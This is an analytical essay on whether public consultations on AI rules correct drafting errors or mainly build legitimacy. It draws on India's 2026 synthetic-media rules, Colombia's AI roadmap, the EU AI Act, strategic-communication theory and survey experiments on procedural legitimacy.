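# When stakeholder consultation in AI policy builds legitimacy rather than correcting errors

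## What consultation on AI rules is and what it is meant to do

In a consultation, a public body formally asks for outside views on a decision that it will make itself. The practice is much older than AI policy. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) recounts that a 1946 law required American federal agencies to publish proposed rules and let the public comment before the final version took effect, and that Colombia's 1991 constitution recognises several forms of citizen participation. Governments now use the same tools for AI. They publish a draft or discussion paper, set a deadline, collect replies from "stakeholders" (companies, campaigners, researchers and citizens) and then publish a decision. The replies can help correct mistakes in the draft, and they can also make the decision easier to accept, even if the text doesn't change.

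In October 2025, for example, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published draft amendments to its rules for online platforms. AI-generated content would have to carry a label covering at least 10 per cent of a picture, or the first 10 per cent of an audio clip. On 6 November the human rights organisation WITNESS (2025) sent the ministry five recommendations. It called the 10 per cent label impractical and asked for an exemption for assistive uses such as captioning and translation. It also urged the ministry to drop a requirement that large platforms automatically verify users' declarations, because AI detection is too unreliable.

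The ministry issued the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. They replaced the 10 per cent label with a requirement that content be "clearly and prominently labelled", as the law firm Freshfields reports, and exempted routine edits such as colour correction and noise reduction. The automated checks stayed. The ministry also added duties that were not in the draft, including filtering before publication, and cut the time for obeying a government takedown order from 36 hours to three. WITNESS's *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) welcomes the new labelling rule and the exemption as "genuine improvements" but objects that nobody outside government had a chance to comment on the additions. CCIA's *India’s 2026 AI- and Content-Related Amendments to IT Rules* (2026), from a technology companies' association that seldom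 shares human rights campaigners' complaints, makes the same objection and asks the government to reopen the consultation.

So what had the consultation achieved? The answer differs from clause to clause, and it takes a few terms to give it.

### Errors, concessions and endorsements

An *error* in a draft is a false factual claim, a legal flaw, an ambiguity or an unworkable requirement that defeats the rule's stated aim. The Indian draft's definition of synthetic information is a good candidate. It covered anything "algorithmically created, generated, modified or altered" on a computer that reasonably appears authentic, which includes a photograph sharpened by a phone camera. The ministry wanted labels to help people tell synthetic content from authentic media, and a label on nearly every phone picture would not have done that.

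*Error correction* is a change that removes an error because a comment showed it was one. The exemption for routine edits probably qualifies. In a December 2025 interview carried by Business Standard, India's IT Secretary, S Krishnan, said that phones enhance whatever they record and that companies had asked for assurance that such technical changes would not count. He thought the request was reasonable, but he would not exempt an edit merely for being small, because AI can reverse the meaning of a recorded conversation by altering two or three words. This is about the strongest evidence of correction available without the internal files, since an official repeats a fact that commenters supplied, accepts it as a reason and works out its limits.

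A *concession* is a change made to win or keep someone's support, without new information about an error. For example, a government might give AI developers an extra year to comply because they threaten to fight the bill, without having learned anything new about how long the work takes. India's 10 per cent label is harder to classify. Perhaps commenters persuaded the ministry that a fixed size was unworkable, or perhaps platforms disliked it and the ministry wanted their support. In the interview, Krishnan discussed enhancements but not the size of the label. The ministry still favoured conspicuous labels in April 2026, when it proposed that they stay visible for the whole display, according to Outlook Money (2026).

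*Acknowledgement* is a reply that mentions a comment but leaves the text as it was. Colombia's science ministry came close to doing only this with its roadmap for the ethical adoption of AI. It took comments from 29 January to 6 February 2024, received 73 replies and published the final version six days after the consultation closed. In that version, the ministry credits citizens with having "improved" the roadmap. Aaronson and Moreno found that it kept the structure and content of the original draft, with no changes marked as coming from the consultation. When they wrote to the ministry, it answered that its technical team had analysed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones. The reply they quote does not identify any altered passages, so readers cannot tell whether the consultation led to small corrections.

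*Endorsement* is support, or the appearance of support, that a decision gains because people took part in making it. In his interview, for example, Krishnan also said that the industry understood the logic of labelling and that there had been no serious pushback. He was treating companies that had written in to get the rules narrowed as evidence that the rules were acceptable. By March 2026, CCIA was asking the government to pause the rules.

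Endorsement matters because it contributes to *legitimacy*, which has two senses. Normative legitimacy is a decision's right to be obeyed because of how it was made or what it achieves. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision was properly made and that they should accept it. A consultation can increase perceived legitimacy without increasing normative legitimacy. It can also influence the text before it opens, because the *drafter*, meaning the official, agency or appointed expert who writes the text, may expect objections and change it in advance. Comparing the draft with the final text won't reveal this *anticipatory change*.

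### Three reasons to consult

The usual account of why governments should consult goes back to Daniel Fiorino, who worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency. In 1990 he set out three arguments for public participation in decisions on environmental risk. The normative argument is that people have a right to a say, and that rule by experts alone does not fit democratic ideals. The instrumental argument is that participation makes decisions more legitimate, so that people trust them. The substantive argument is that lay people's judgements about risk can be at least as sound as those of experts, and that decisions improve when officials draw on them.

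Each argument for consultation has its own test. The argument that people have a right to a say depends on who could speak and whether anyone considered what they said. The trust argument depends on what people believe afterwards, which a survey can measure. Only the substantive argument depends on the text of the rule, and whether it has fewer errors than it would have had without consultation.

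Official documents rarely separate these three purposes. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 American report that cites Fiorino's scheme, recommends broad deliberation because it can make the process "more democratic, legitimate, and informative", which covers all three. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, has advised governments to engage people early in a technology's development because this deepens understanding, builds trust and aligns innovation with society's needs. Colombia's ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had wanted to "validate and enrich" its roadmap. Validating the roadmap means getting it endorsed, while enriching it may include correcting it. The ministry sought both through one online form in a little over a week.

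A single comment period can legitimately both inform the drafter and reassure the public. But people tend to treat success at one purpose as success at all its purposes, and officials seldom go back to check. The National Academies conceded that there was little systematic knowledge about what works in public participation, partly because agencies that had tried it rarely reported the results. Their best example of the substantive benefit is the modest one that people who live near a site may know about local conditions that show an assumption in the technical analysis is wrong.

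### The forms, and what each one promises

Forms of consultation differ greatly in what participants have to do. Beierle (1998), in *Public Participation in Environmental Decisions*, sorts the American forms into traditional ones, such as public hearings, notice and comment, and advisory committees, and newer ones, such as negotiated rules and citizen juries. Five forms matter most for AI rules.

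An *open call for comments* lets anybody write in, but a commenter must hear of the call, read the draft, work out which clause is wrong and say so before the deadline, normally without pay. WITNESS went through the Indian draft rule by rule and supplied replacement wording for several clauses, which few private citizens could do.

A *targeted questionnaire* requires less initiative from respondents, because officials choose the questions and often the recipients, but it also limits people to what officials thought to ask. Open calls can include long questionnaires too. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked nine main questions and 52 sub-questions about AI models whose parameters are public. Most of the 326 respondents answered only a few.

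Members of a *drafting group* spend months working on the text itself and have to negotiate its wording with people who want something else. WITNESS belongs to such a group for the EU's code on the transparency of AI-generated content, alongside media organisations and companies. A *standing advisory body* keeps the same members from one decision to the next, so they can learn about the drafter's problems over time. After its 2023 consultation, Australia appointed a temporary expert group to help design safeguards for AI and said it would explore a permanent one.

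In a *citizens' panel*, organisers choose ordinary citizens who do not represent an organisation, inform them about the subject and ask for their judgement. When the subject is a technology, specialists call this participatory technology assessment. In *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989), Fiorino reports Harvey Brooks's argument that lay juries are reasonably representative, can question experts at length and are hard for lobbyists to reach. Panel members give up far more time than people who fill in a form. Organisers mainly want their views about values and do not expect them to find drafting errors.

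Governments can combine these. Australia's 2023 exercise brought in 510 written submissions on a discussion paper, and 345 people joined a virtual town hall.

In the same article, Fiorino describes a "participatory dilemma" in which people expect more influence over decisions than political institutions give them. The most widely used tool for managing that expectation is the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2) spectrum, which ranks exercises by what the organiser promises.

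| Level | What the organiser promises | Forms that usually fit |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | To keep people informed | Explanatory pages, briefings |
| Consult | To listen, acknowledge concerns and report how input influenced the decision | Open calls, questionnaires |
| Involve | To make sure the options directly reflect people's concerns | Workshops, some advisory bodies and citizens' panels |
| Collaborate | To build people's advice into the decision as far as possible | Drafting groups |
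| Empower | To implement what the public decides | Binding votes |

The right-hand column is only a rough fit. A drafting group ranks no higher than an open call if its convenor is free to ignore it.

Most consultations on AI rules sit at the second level, where the organiser promises to listen and report back but not to change anything, which is less than commenters tend to assume. IAP2 regards the lower levels as legitimate when time, resources or the nature of the decision call for them. The law often rules out the top level, because American agencies generally may not delegate their decisions, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Spectrum of engagement*. It would therefore be unfair to blame a regulator for keeping the final word, but reasonable to ask whether it reported back as promised. Outsiders cannot always find out. For a further set of draft amendments in March 2026,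 the Indian ministry announced that it would never disclose the submissions, so that people could write freely (The Tribune, 2026).

Aaronson and Moreno added two steps to the spectrum, "acknowledge" and "responsive", and rated their three countries. Australia, Colombia and the United States all reached "acknowledge", but none reached "responsive". Even Australia fell short because they judged that it had not really changed policy, although its interim response linked public concerns to particular measures and replied to individual submissions. This standard is demanding and slightly odd. A government could meet it by changing policy to placate a lobby, but not by reading a mistaken comment, rejecting it and explaining why. The original spectrum has the same gap, since it grades how much influence people are promised but not whether the text improves.

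The spectrum is being revised. JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), by a consultant who took part in the revision, describes proposals that went to IAP2's international body in late July 2026 and were then awaiting approval. "Inform" would no longer count as participation, and "Consult" would become "Providing Input" because "consult" carries legal weight in many countries.

### The EU's AI Act

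The EU has consulted on AI more often, and at more stages, than most governments, because its AI Act leaves so much detail to later documents. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, which are listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The top level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for loans, come next and carry the heaviest duties. Limited-risk systems have lighter duties, and the rest have almost none.

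Besides these levels, the Act sets separate duties for providers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can be used for many tasks and include the models behind chatbots.

Much of what companies need to know is not in the Act itself. The European Commission has published separate guidelines on the banned practices and on what counts as an AI system. Companies can also follow voluntary *codes of practice* to show that they meet their legal duties. One code covers general-purpose models, and the companies it would govern helped draft it. The Act, the guidelines and the codes each have their own drafters and their own round of comments. A comment on a guideline can clear up an ambiguity in the Act but cannot amend it.

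The first eight bans have applied since February 2025. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, added a ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. That ban takes effect in December 2026. The package also postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into products as safety components from August 2027 to August 2028. Raposo, who had long thought the high-risk rules too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" because they delay the rules without fixing them.

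## How comments can remove errors from a draft

India's exemption for routine photo edits depended on four things. Companies noticed that the draft's definition covered ordinary phone pictures and told the ministry. Their comments reached the officials revising the rule. Those officials recognized that the objection was valid, and they were still free to narrow the definition. If any of these had been missing, the final rules might have required a label on nearly every phone picture.

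### The chance of a correction

These four conditions apply to any error in any draft, and each has some probability of being met:

- Someone sees the error and reports it (*d*).
- The report reaches the drafter (*r*).
- The drafter recognises that the report is right (*v*).
- The drafter is free to change the text (*c*).

The chance of correction is then *d* × *r* × *v* × *c*. Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so *v* is the chance that a drafter recognises an error once someone has reported it and the report has reached the drafter. This assumes that a drafter who recognises an error and is free to fix it will do so. The model and the numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real consultation.

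Suppose 300 people comment on a draft, and each has a 0.02 probability of spotting and reporting a particular error. If they work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.98^300, or about 0.002, so the probability *d* that at least one person reports it is about 0.998. With only the first 100 commenters, *d* would be about 0.87.

But commenters often rely on someone else's reading of the draft. Companies endorse their trade association's submission, and campaigners' supporters copy a template. If the 300 replies repeat just 10 positions, the draft has in effect had 10 readers, and *d* = 1 − 0.98^10, or about 0.18. The number of replies the ministry announces therefore doesn't show how many independent readers the draft had.

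In the better case, where *d* is 0.998, the chance of correction is 6 per cent if *r* is 0.5, *v* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.2. Doubling the number of commenters to 600 leaves it at 6 per cent, because somebody was already almost certain to report the error. A government might raise *c* from 0.2 to 0.8 by consulting before ministers have committed to a text, which would lift the chance of correction to 24 per cent.

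More commenters help catch obscure errors. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of spotting the problem, *d* is 0.26 with 300 independent commenters and 0.63 with 1,000. But the extra replies may lower *r* if nobody has time to read them all.

The Indian rules show how hard it is for outsiders to tell where a consultation failed. For the duties that the ministry added after comments closed, such as filtering before publication, *d* was zero for the public because no outsider had seen the text. It is less clear why the ministry kept the automated checks on users' declarations despite WITNESS's objection. Officials may never have read the objection, they may have disagreed with it, or the government may have already decided to have the checks.

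The value of *v* depends a good deal on the type of error. If a clause refers to an article that does not exist, the drafter can confirm this in a minute. If a commenter says that a threshold will catch the wrong AI models, the drafter has to weigh evidence and may reasonably remain unconvinced. *The more the merrier?*, a study of group decisions on strategic problems, found that large groups might not be preferable when a problem is complex and has "low demonstrability", meaning that people who find the right answer have trouble proving it to others. The study did not involve officials reading comments, but they face the same difficulty, and a hundred people objecting to a threshold may not make it any easier for them to see who is right.

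### Many changes, few corrections

Researchers can count how many of the requested changes a drafter made, but that number is a poor guide to how many errors the drafter removed, because most requests may have nothing to do with errors.

Commenters might ask for 200 changes, of which 20 would fix real errors. If the drafter accepts 60 per cent of those 20 and 10 per cent of the other 180, the draft gets 30 changes, but only 12 are corrections. The other 18 may be concessions or harmless rewording, and some could introduce new errors. Eight of the reported errors remain, along with any that nobody reported.

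Two other drafters, given the same 200 requests, might behave like this:

| Drafter | Share of error fixes accepted | Share of other requests accepted | Changes made | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60% | 10% | 30 | 12 |
| Eager to please | 60% | 30% | 66 | 12 |
| Strict but careful | 90% | 5% | 27 | 18 |

The eager drafter makes more than twice as many changes as the drafter in the original example but corrects no additional errors. The strict drafter corrects the most errors with the fewest changes, yet would probably get the most complaints about not listening.

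### What commenters keep to themselves

People who spot an error do not always report it. A company that finds an ambiguity that exempts its product has a reason to say nothing. So does a campaign group that notices an exaggerated estimate of harm in a draft it supports. If 280 of the 300 commenters in the example benefit from the error, only the other 20 would report it, and *d* drops from 0.998 to 0.33.

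When governments sell radio spectrum, they often consult prospective bidders about reserve prices and permitted uses. *Competitive Information Disclosure to an Auctioneer* describes how bidders use these consultations to lobby for rules that favour them, and in doing so may reveal useful information to the auctioneer. The auctioneer needs that information, but the bidders choose what to reveal.

Motives also affect *v*, because a drafter who knows that commenters have interests will discount what they write. Since the 1980s, economists have studied how much a biased adviser can still convey, and their answer depends on whether anyone can check the adviser's claims.

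Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied claims that nobody can check. In their model, an informed adviser wants a somewhat different decision than the decision-maker does. They proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by behaving differently, the adviser reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

Suppose a ministry must set a deadline for a new duty on an AI developer. Only the developer knows how long compliance will take, and the ministry considers anything from 0 to 12 months equally likely. The ministry wants the deadline to match the time needed, while the developer wants one month more. Each side is less satisfied the further the deadline is from its ideal, whether earlier or later. If the ministry believed any exact figure the developer gave, a developer that needed five months would ask for six. The ministry would learn to subtract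 a month, the developer would learn to add two, and soon the ministry could learn nothing from an exact figure.

A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the developer says only whether it needs less or more than four months. If it says "less", the ministry grants two months, the middle of that range, and if it says "more", the ministry grants eight. A developer that needs three months wants four, and it tells the truth because two is closer to four than eight is. One that needs six wants seven, and it also tells the truth because eight is closer to seven than two is.

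If the developer wanted only half a month extra, three ranges would work (0 to 2 months, 2 to 6, and 6 to 12). If it wanted three months extra, the ministry could learn nothing from it. In this example, the number of usable ranges is the largest whole number *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1) times the bias is less than 12 months. More generally, Sobel and Crawford conclude that, under some further assumptions, advice becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Cai and Wang's laboratory experiments (*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, 2006) support this, although the participants revealed more than the theory predicts. Real commenters may likewise be somewhat more candid than their interests suggest.

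The history of this theorem also shows how long an error can go uncorrected, even when experts read the paper. The 1982 paper is one of the best known in economics, and its theorem is correct, but its proof contained incorrect statements. Kono and Kandori (2021) published a counterexample and a corrected proof 39 years later. Some earlier readers may well have noticed the problem but not thought it worth reporting.

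Advisers can convey much more when others can check their evidence. Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) examines the popular belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. In its model, the parties can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.

Sometimes competition is unnecessary. If a regulator knows that every developer has run a certain safety test, the developer with the best score will publish it. The regulator will then assume that the silent developers did worse, so the one with the second-best score will publish too, to avoid being grouped with them. This continues down the list, so the regulator can learn even from a developer's silence. But this works only if the regulator knows that the test exists and what each developer would want to hide. A regulator who doesn't know these things can't infer anything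 from silence, and Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between the parties is then not generally sufficient either.

According to the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, rivals reveal everything if, whatever the truth is, at least one of them wants it known. That party also needs the evidence, which is a serious obstacle for AI rules. Campaigners may want to show that a safety requirement is too weak when only the developers hold the test results. Sometimes no participant wants the truth known. For example, if a clause pushes costs onto small firms that did not comment, developers and campaigners may both be content to leave it alone.

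Commenting also takes time and money, which can make a larger crowd less useful. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, showed that when disclosing evidence is costly, parties may disclose less if they expect others to disclose, and the decision-maker can be worse off with more parties. In the four-condition model, the chance that each commenter reports an error may therefore fall as the number of commenters rises. If 300 commenters rely on each other so much that this chance drops from 0.02 to 0.001, *d* is 0.26, whereas it would be 0.64 with 50 commenters who each stayed at 0.02.

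#### A test on European chemicals rules

*Environmental Regulation Informed by Biased Stakeholders* (Ambec and Coria, 2024), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, applies this kind of theory to public consultations. In the model, a regulator must authorise or ban a product and should ban it if the expected harm exceeds the economic benefit. Firms give too little weight to harm, and environmental organisations give it too much. For example, a firm might recommend a ban only if the harm is more than twice the benefit, while an environmental organisation might recommend authorisation only if the benefit is at least twice the harm.

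If the benefit is 30 and the harm 100, both the firm and the environmental organisation recommend a ban, and they are right. If the benefit is 80, the firm wants authorisation and the organisation wants a ban, so the regulator knows only that the benefit is between 50 and 200. Advice is therefore most useful when it goes against the adviser's usual bias. The regulator should impose a ban when a firm asks for one and authorise a product when an environmental organisation says it is acceptable.

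The model also supports hearing both sides. A regulator who hears only firms risks authorising harmful products, and one who hears only environmental organisations risks banning good ones. Hearing both makes each mistake less likely than hearing only the side biased towards it, although neither risk disappears. When the two sides disagree, as they usually will, Ambec and Coria recommend following a national authority, whose bias is smaller even if nobody knows its direction.

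They compared the model with 4,939 comments from 1,245 stakeholders on chemicals proposed for strict control in the EU. Only 3 per cent of the comments from firms and industry supported regulation, against 90 per cent of those from environmental organisations.

| Group | Average support for chemicals the EU later regulated | Average support for chemicals it did not regulate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms and industry | 11% | 4% |
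| National authorities | 90% | 78% |
| Environmental organisations | 94% | 92% |

The differences for firms and national authorities are statistically significant and agree with the theory. The theory's other predictions fit the data less well. It predicts that opposition from environmental organisations should weigh heavily against regulation, but Ambec and Coria found no significant effect. It also predicts that a chemical will be regulated if even one firm supports a ban, but at least one firm supported regulation for 40 per cent of the chemicals the EU regulated and 52 per cent of those it did not.

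The result for firms is also weaker than it looks. Ambec and Coria say that most of the supportive comments in this category came from "industrial entities", but their example is the European Trade Union Confederation. A trade union body that wants to protect workers from toxic substances is not arguing against its own interests. They add that a firm may support regulation in order to raise its rivals' costs. A large AI company that calls for strict licensing could have the same motive, so a drafter should ask who would find the rule hardest to meet before assuming that the company is arguing against its own interests.

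The data show which comments were associated with regulation, and so are evidence of influence. They do not show whether the EU made the right decision about each chemical, so that influence may or may not have corrected any errors.

Bias does not have to be deliberate. In 2017, the European Chemicals Agency compared firms' own estimates of the benefits and costs of continuing to use hazardous chemicals with those of technical experts. The firms' combined ratio of benefits to costs was 100 to 1, and the experts' was 15 to 1. Ambec and Coria could not tell whether the firms were being strategic or were just bad at assessing risk, but the distinction matters little to a drafter deciding how far to trust the figures.

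### Do diverse groups find better answers?

A popular argument for consulting widely is that a varied crowd will find things that a panel of experts would miss. The best-known support for it comes from Hong and Page (2004), who reported in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a randomly selected team beat a team of the best individual performers. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has made this result central to her argument that democracy makes better decisions than rule by experts. The result would also strongly support open calls for comment if it applied to them.

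Hong and Page used a computer simulation and a theorem. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeats the simulation. The simulation has a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random height from 1 to 100 that represents the quality of an answer. Each problem solver is a set of three different numbers from 1 to 12, such as (12, 4, 5). This solver checks the point 12 places ahead and moves there if it is higher, then tries 4, then 5, and repeats until none of the three leads to a higher point. The next solver in the team continues from there. The team finishes when no solver can find a higher point.

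Over 1,000 random landscapes, teams of nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82, and teams of the nine best reached 92.53. The random team won 97.6 per cent of the time. The best solvers lost because they were too similar. On one landscape, all nine used the numbers 4 and 12, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

A small example from *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates the theorem. A clause has four possible versions, A, B, C and D, each better than the last. One reviewer can improve A to B and C to D but sees nothing wrong with B. Another can only improve B to C. The first reviewer is better on average, but ten copies of that reviewer starting with A will all stop at B. Working together, the two reviewers can get from A to D.

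In 2014, the mathematician Thompson criticized both parts of the work in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*. She gave a counterexample in which the solvers move back and forth between two equally good answers and never reach the best one. Adding an assumption that rules out ties repairs the theorem, but Thompson argued that the repaired theorem is trivial. It assumes that no solver can always find the best answer alone and that all of them together always can, then concludes that the whole group does better than copies of one member.

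The proof relies on having many copies of each solver. Thompson explained that with six types of solver, you could choose a random team by rolling a die 50 times, and it would almost certainly include all six types. To choose the team of best solvers, you would roll the die 10,000 times and pick the best 50 from the results, which would almost certainly be 50 copies of the same solver. A real employer or ministry never has to choose between two such teams.

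Thompson thought the simulation showed the benefits of randomness. When she built the most diverse teams possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median random team. She also pointed out that the measure, which counts how often two solvers' numbers differ, could just as well measure hostility, and the simulation's result would then be that "hostility trumps ability".

Thompson's critics had some good replies. Grim and colleagues report that Page (2015) easily worked around one part of her critique and that Kuehn (2017) found that the rest does little damage to how political theorists use the result. Grim and colleagues also rejected Thompson's explanation of the simulation. Teams they chose to cover as many different numbers as possible significantly outperformed random ones. Random teams do well because they cover more of the possible approaches, and Hong and Page's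 measure does not track coverage closely.

Grim and colleagues nonetheless found that the result does not hold generally. On a fully random landscape, a solver that does well once is no more likely to do well next time, so the "best" solvers are just lucky. The researchers therefore smoothed the landscapes by giving neighbouring points similar heights, so that skill carried over from one problem to another. Once the randomly chosen heights were more than about four points apart on average, the best solvers beat random teams, though only narrowly (0.760 against 0.756 in one comparison). Random teams regained the lead when solvers could draw on a larger range of numbers.

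Romaniega, who wrote partly in answer to Thompson's critics, goes further and argues that ability beats diversity under more realistic assumptions. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when. Experiments with people have found both positive and negative effects of diversity, according to *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning*. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports a rough pattern in earlier research, with diversity mattering more for estimating quantities and ability more for hard technical problems. Finding a legal flaw in an AI rule is probably closer to a hard technical problem, while noticing that a labelling rule would affect captions for deaf people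 may depend more on who reads the draft.

Consultation differs from all these models in a more important way. Hong and Page's solvers agree about which answers are better, never make an answer worse, and pass each improvement directly to the next solver, so three of the four conditions, *r*, *v* and *c*, equal 1. In a consultation, developers and campaigners often disagree about what would improve the draft, and neither can change it. Even if the theorem's defenders are entirely right, a more diverse set of commenters would raise only *d*.

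Adding commenters could raise *d* considerably if they read the draft differently from earlier ones. A ministry that has received 300 replies repeating 10 positions has a *d* of 0.18, and 300 more replies repeating those positions would not change it. Ten more commenters, each with a new position, would raise it to 0.33.

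## How being consulted makes a decision acceptable

People may think better of a decision after reading in the news that a ministry consulted 300 organisations, even if they can't tell whether those organisations held 300 positions or 10, or whether the ministry was still free to change anything. Experiments can show whether people react this way, which is a matter of perceived legitimacy, but surveys can't settle whether they have good reason to, which is a matter of normative legitimacy.

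### Where legitimacy might come from

Political scientists often start from Fritz Scharpf's distinction between input and output legitimacy. A decision has input legitimacy if the people it affects, or their representatives, could take part in making it, and output legitimacy if it works. Vivien Schmidt added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on what happens in between: how wide a range of interests officials heard, whether people with different interests could argue with one another, and whether outsiders could follow the process.

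Companies and campaigners could comment on the draft of India's rules on AI-generated content, which gives the rules some input legitimacy. But the ministry added duties after comments had closed, which weakened their throughput legitimacy. Their output legitimacy depends on whether the labels help people recognise synthetic content. Removing an error from a draft adds to output legitimacy, but a ministry can improve input and throughput legitimacy without changing the draft.

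The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that a law's authority rests partly on the tendency of the procedure behind it to reach right answers. The procedure must do better than chance, in a way that people with many different reasonable outlooks could accept. He points out that if fairness were all that mattered, a legislature could settle its disputes by tossing a coin, which gives each side an equal chance. Being right isn't enough either, since an expert who knows the best policy does not thereby gain the right to impose it on everyone else. On Estlund's account, the procedure's authority also covers its mistakes, just as a jury's verdict binds even when the jury is wrong, provided that the trial was of a kind that usually gets things right.

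Estlund's idea about democratic lawmaking also applies to comment periods. Consulting before ministers have committed to a text makes errors more likely to be corrected. On a view like Estlund's, that improvement gives some authority even to drafts that still contain an error. If ministers have already made up their minds, so that *c* is zero, the consultation adds no authority of this kind, however many people reply.

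### One rule, five newspaper stories

Beyers and Arras (2020), in *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision‐making*, tested how consultation affects people's opinion of a rule when the rule stays the same. They wrote five versions of a newspaper article about a fictitious proposal from the European Environment Agency to require organic packaging for all food. The costs and benefits were identical in each version, and only the account of who took part varied. They randomly assigned one version to each of 2,138 members of a Belgian survey panel and 228 leaders of companies in food, packaging, retail and hospitality.

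Readers rated the agency's decision and, separately, the procedure used to reach it. The table gives their average approval of the procedure on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Who took part, according to the article | Citizens | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| No outside groups | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Committee of business groups | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Committee of citizen groups | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Open public consultation | 0.44 | 0.39 |
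| Committee of business and citizen groups | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Citizens significantly preferred the mixed committee to the open consultation, which Beyers and Arras had expected to come first. This may be because an article about a committee can name both sides, whereas an open call doesn't guarantee that anyone in particular took part. Citizens rated a committee of business groups no better than no consultation. Company leaders also rated the mixed committee highest, but its lead over the open consultation and the business committee was not statistically significant, and there were fewer than 50 leaders per version.

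So approval of the procedure can rise even when the text does not change. In an older laboratory experiment, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) gave students a work target. Some students could comment before it was set, some only afterwards, when their comments could no longer affect it, and some not at all. Those who commented too late still judged the procedure fairer than those who never commented, although less fair than those who commented in time. Psychologists usually explain this by saying that people take an invitation to speak as a sign of respect.

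Readers who heard about a balanced committee thought better of the agency's methods, but the consultation made no significant difference to approval of the packaging rule among either citizens (average 0.71) or company leaders (average 0.61).

Beyers and Arras nonetheless argue that consultation may help indirectly, because people who approved of the procedure were also more likely to accept the rule. The pattern was strongest on the political right, where people tend to dislike regulation. Among the most right-wing citizens, predicted acceptance was 0.36 for those with a low opinion of the procedure and 0.80 for those with a high one. On the far left, the corresponding figures were 0.72 and 0.91.

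Approving of the procedure probably did not cause citizens to accept the rule. Across all citizens, acceptance of the rule was about 0.5 higher at the top of the procedure scale than at the bottom. The mixed committee raised approval of the procedure by 0.16, so if that approval led people to accept the rule, acceptance should have risen by about 0.08. The measured effect was 0.00, with a margin of error of about ±0.04. A more likely explanation is that people who like a rule rate the procedure behind it more favorably, a possibility that Beyers and Arras raise themselves.

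The design also makes consultation look somewhat better than it might in practice. In a pilot, one version of the article did not mention outside groups, and readers complained that they could not judge the procedure. The final version stated that neither business nor consumer groups had been involved. The gap between 0.35 and 0.51 therefore reflects both approval of consultation and disapproval of an announced exclusion, and governments seldom announce that they consulted nobody. The citizens had also volunteered for the survey panel, only 4.4 per cent of the invited companies took part, and Belgians are used to rules that interest groups have negotiated.

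### Accepting a decision one opposes

A harder test is whether a good procedure can get people to accept a decision they did not want. *Governance reforms and public acceptance of regulatory decisions* (Zeitlin, van der Duin and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 9,022 people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, using the EU's approval of pesticides as the example.

The researchers first showed each person six possible procedures in pairs. The procedures varied at random in who decided, what evidence counted, which effects on farmers mattered, whether anyone monitored a pesticide after approval, and what happened to food prices. The researchers then asked whether farmers should be allowed to use glyphosate, a widely used and much disputed weedkiller. They asked opponents to imagine that the authorities had approved it and supporters to imagine a ban, and asked both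 whether they would accept the decision. In each case, the imagined decision came from one of the procedures that the person had rated most highly.

People who supported the procedure had about 2.1 times the odds of giving a more accepting answer. The difference in probability is smaller. If 30 per cent of people would accept a decision made under a procedure they do not support, about 47 per cent would accept it under a procedure they do support. The effect appeared among both supporters and opponents of glyphosate, but opponents were much less willing to accept an approval than supporters were to accept a ban.

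Zeitlin and colleagues present this as strong evidence against earlier findings that procedures matter little when people dislike the outcome. The evidence is weaker than one would expect from an experiment. The features of the procedures were random, but in the second stage each participant saw a personal favourite, so the comparison is between people who liked their favourite and people who disliked even the best procedure they had seen. The second group may distrust regulators in general, and would then reject an unwelcome decision whatever procedure produced it. The researchers controlled for age, education, income, political ideology and other factors, but not for everything that might make a person hard to please.

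None of the procedures mentioned stakeholder consultation, so the study shows, at most, that liking a procedure makes an unwelcome decision easier to accept. It leaves open whether consulting people would make them like the procedure enough to accept such a decision.

Earlier research gives reason to doubt that consultation makes decisions more acceptable, especially on contentious subjects. Zeitlin and colleagues describe a study in which Earle and Siegrist asked Americans and Swiss about several environmental and health risks. When people thought an issue was unimportant, as with medical X-rays, those who approved of the participation also tended to approve of the decision. When they thought it was important, as the Swiss did with genetically engineered food, fair participation made no difference, and people judged the decision by whether they agreed with it. If the same holds for AI, consultation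 would do most to make people accept technical rules that few have heard of, and least for rules on matters like facial recognition, about which many already have firm views.

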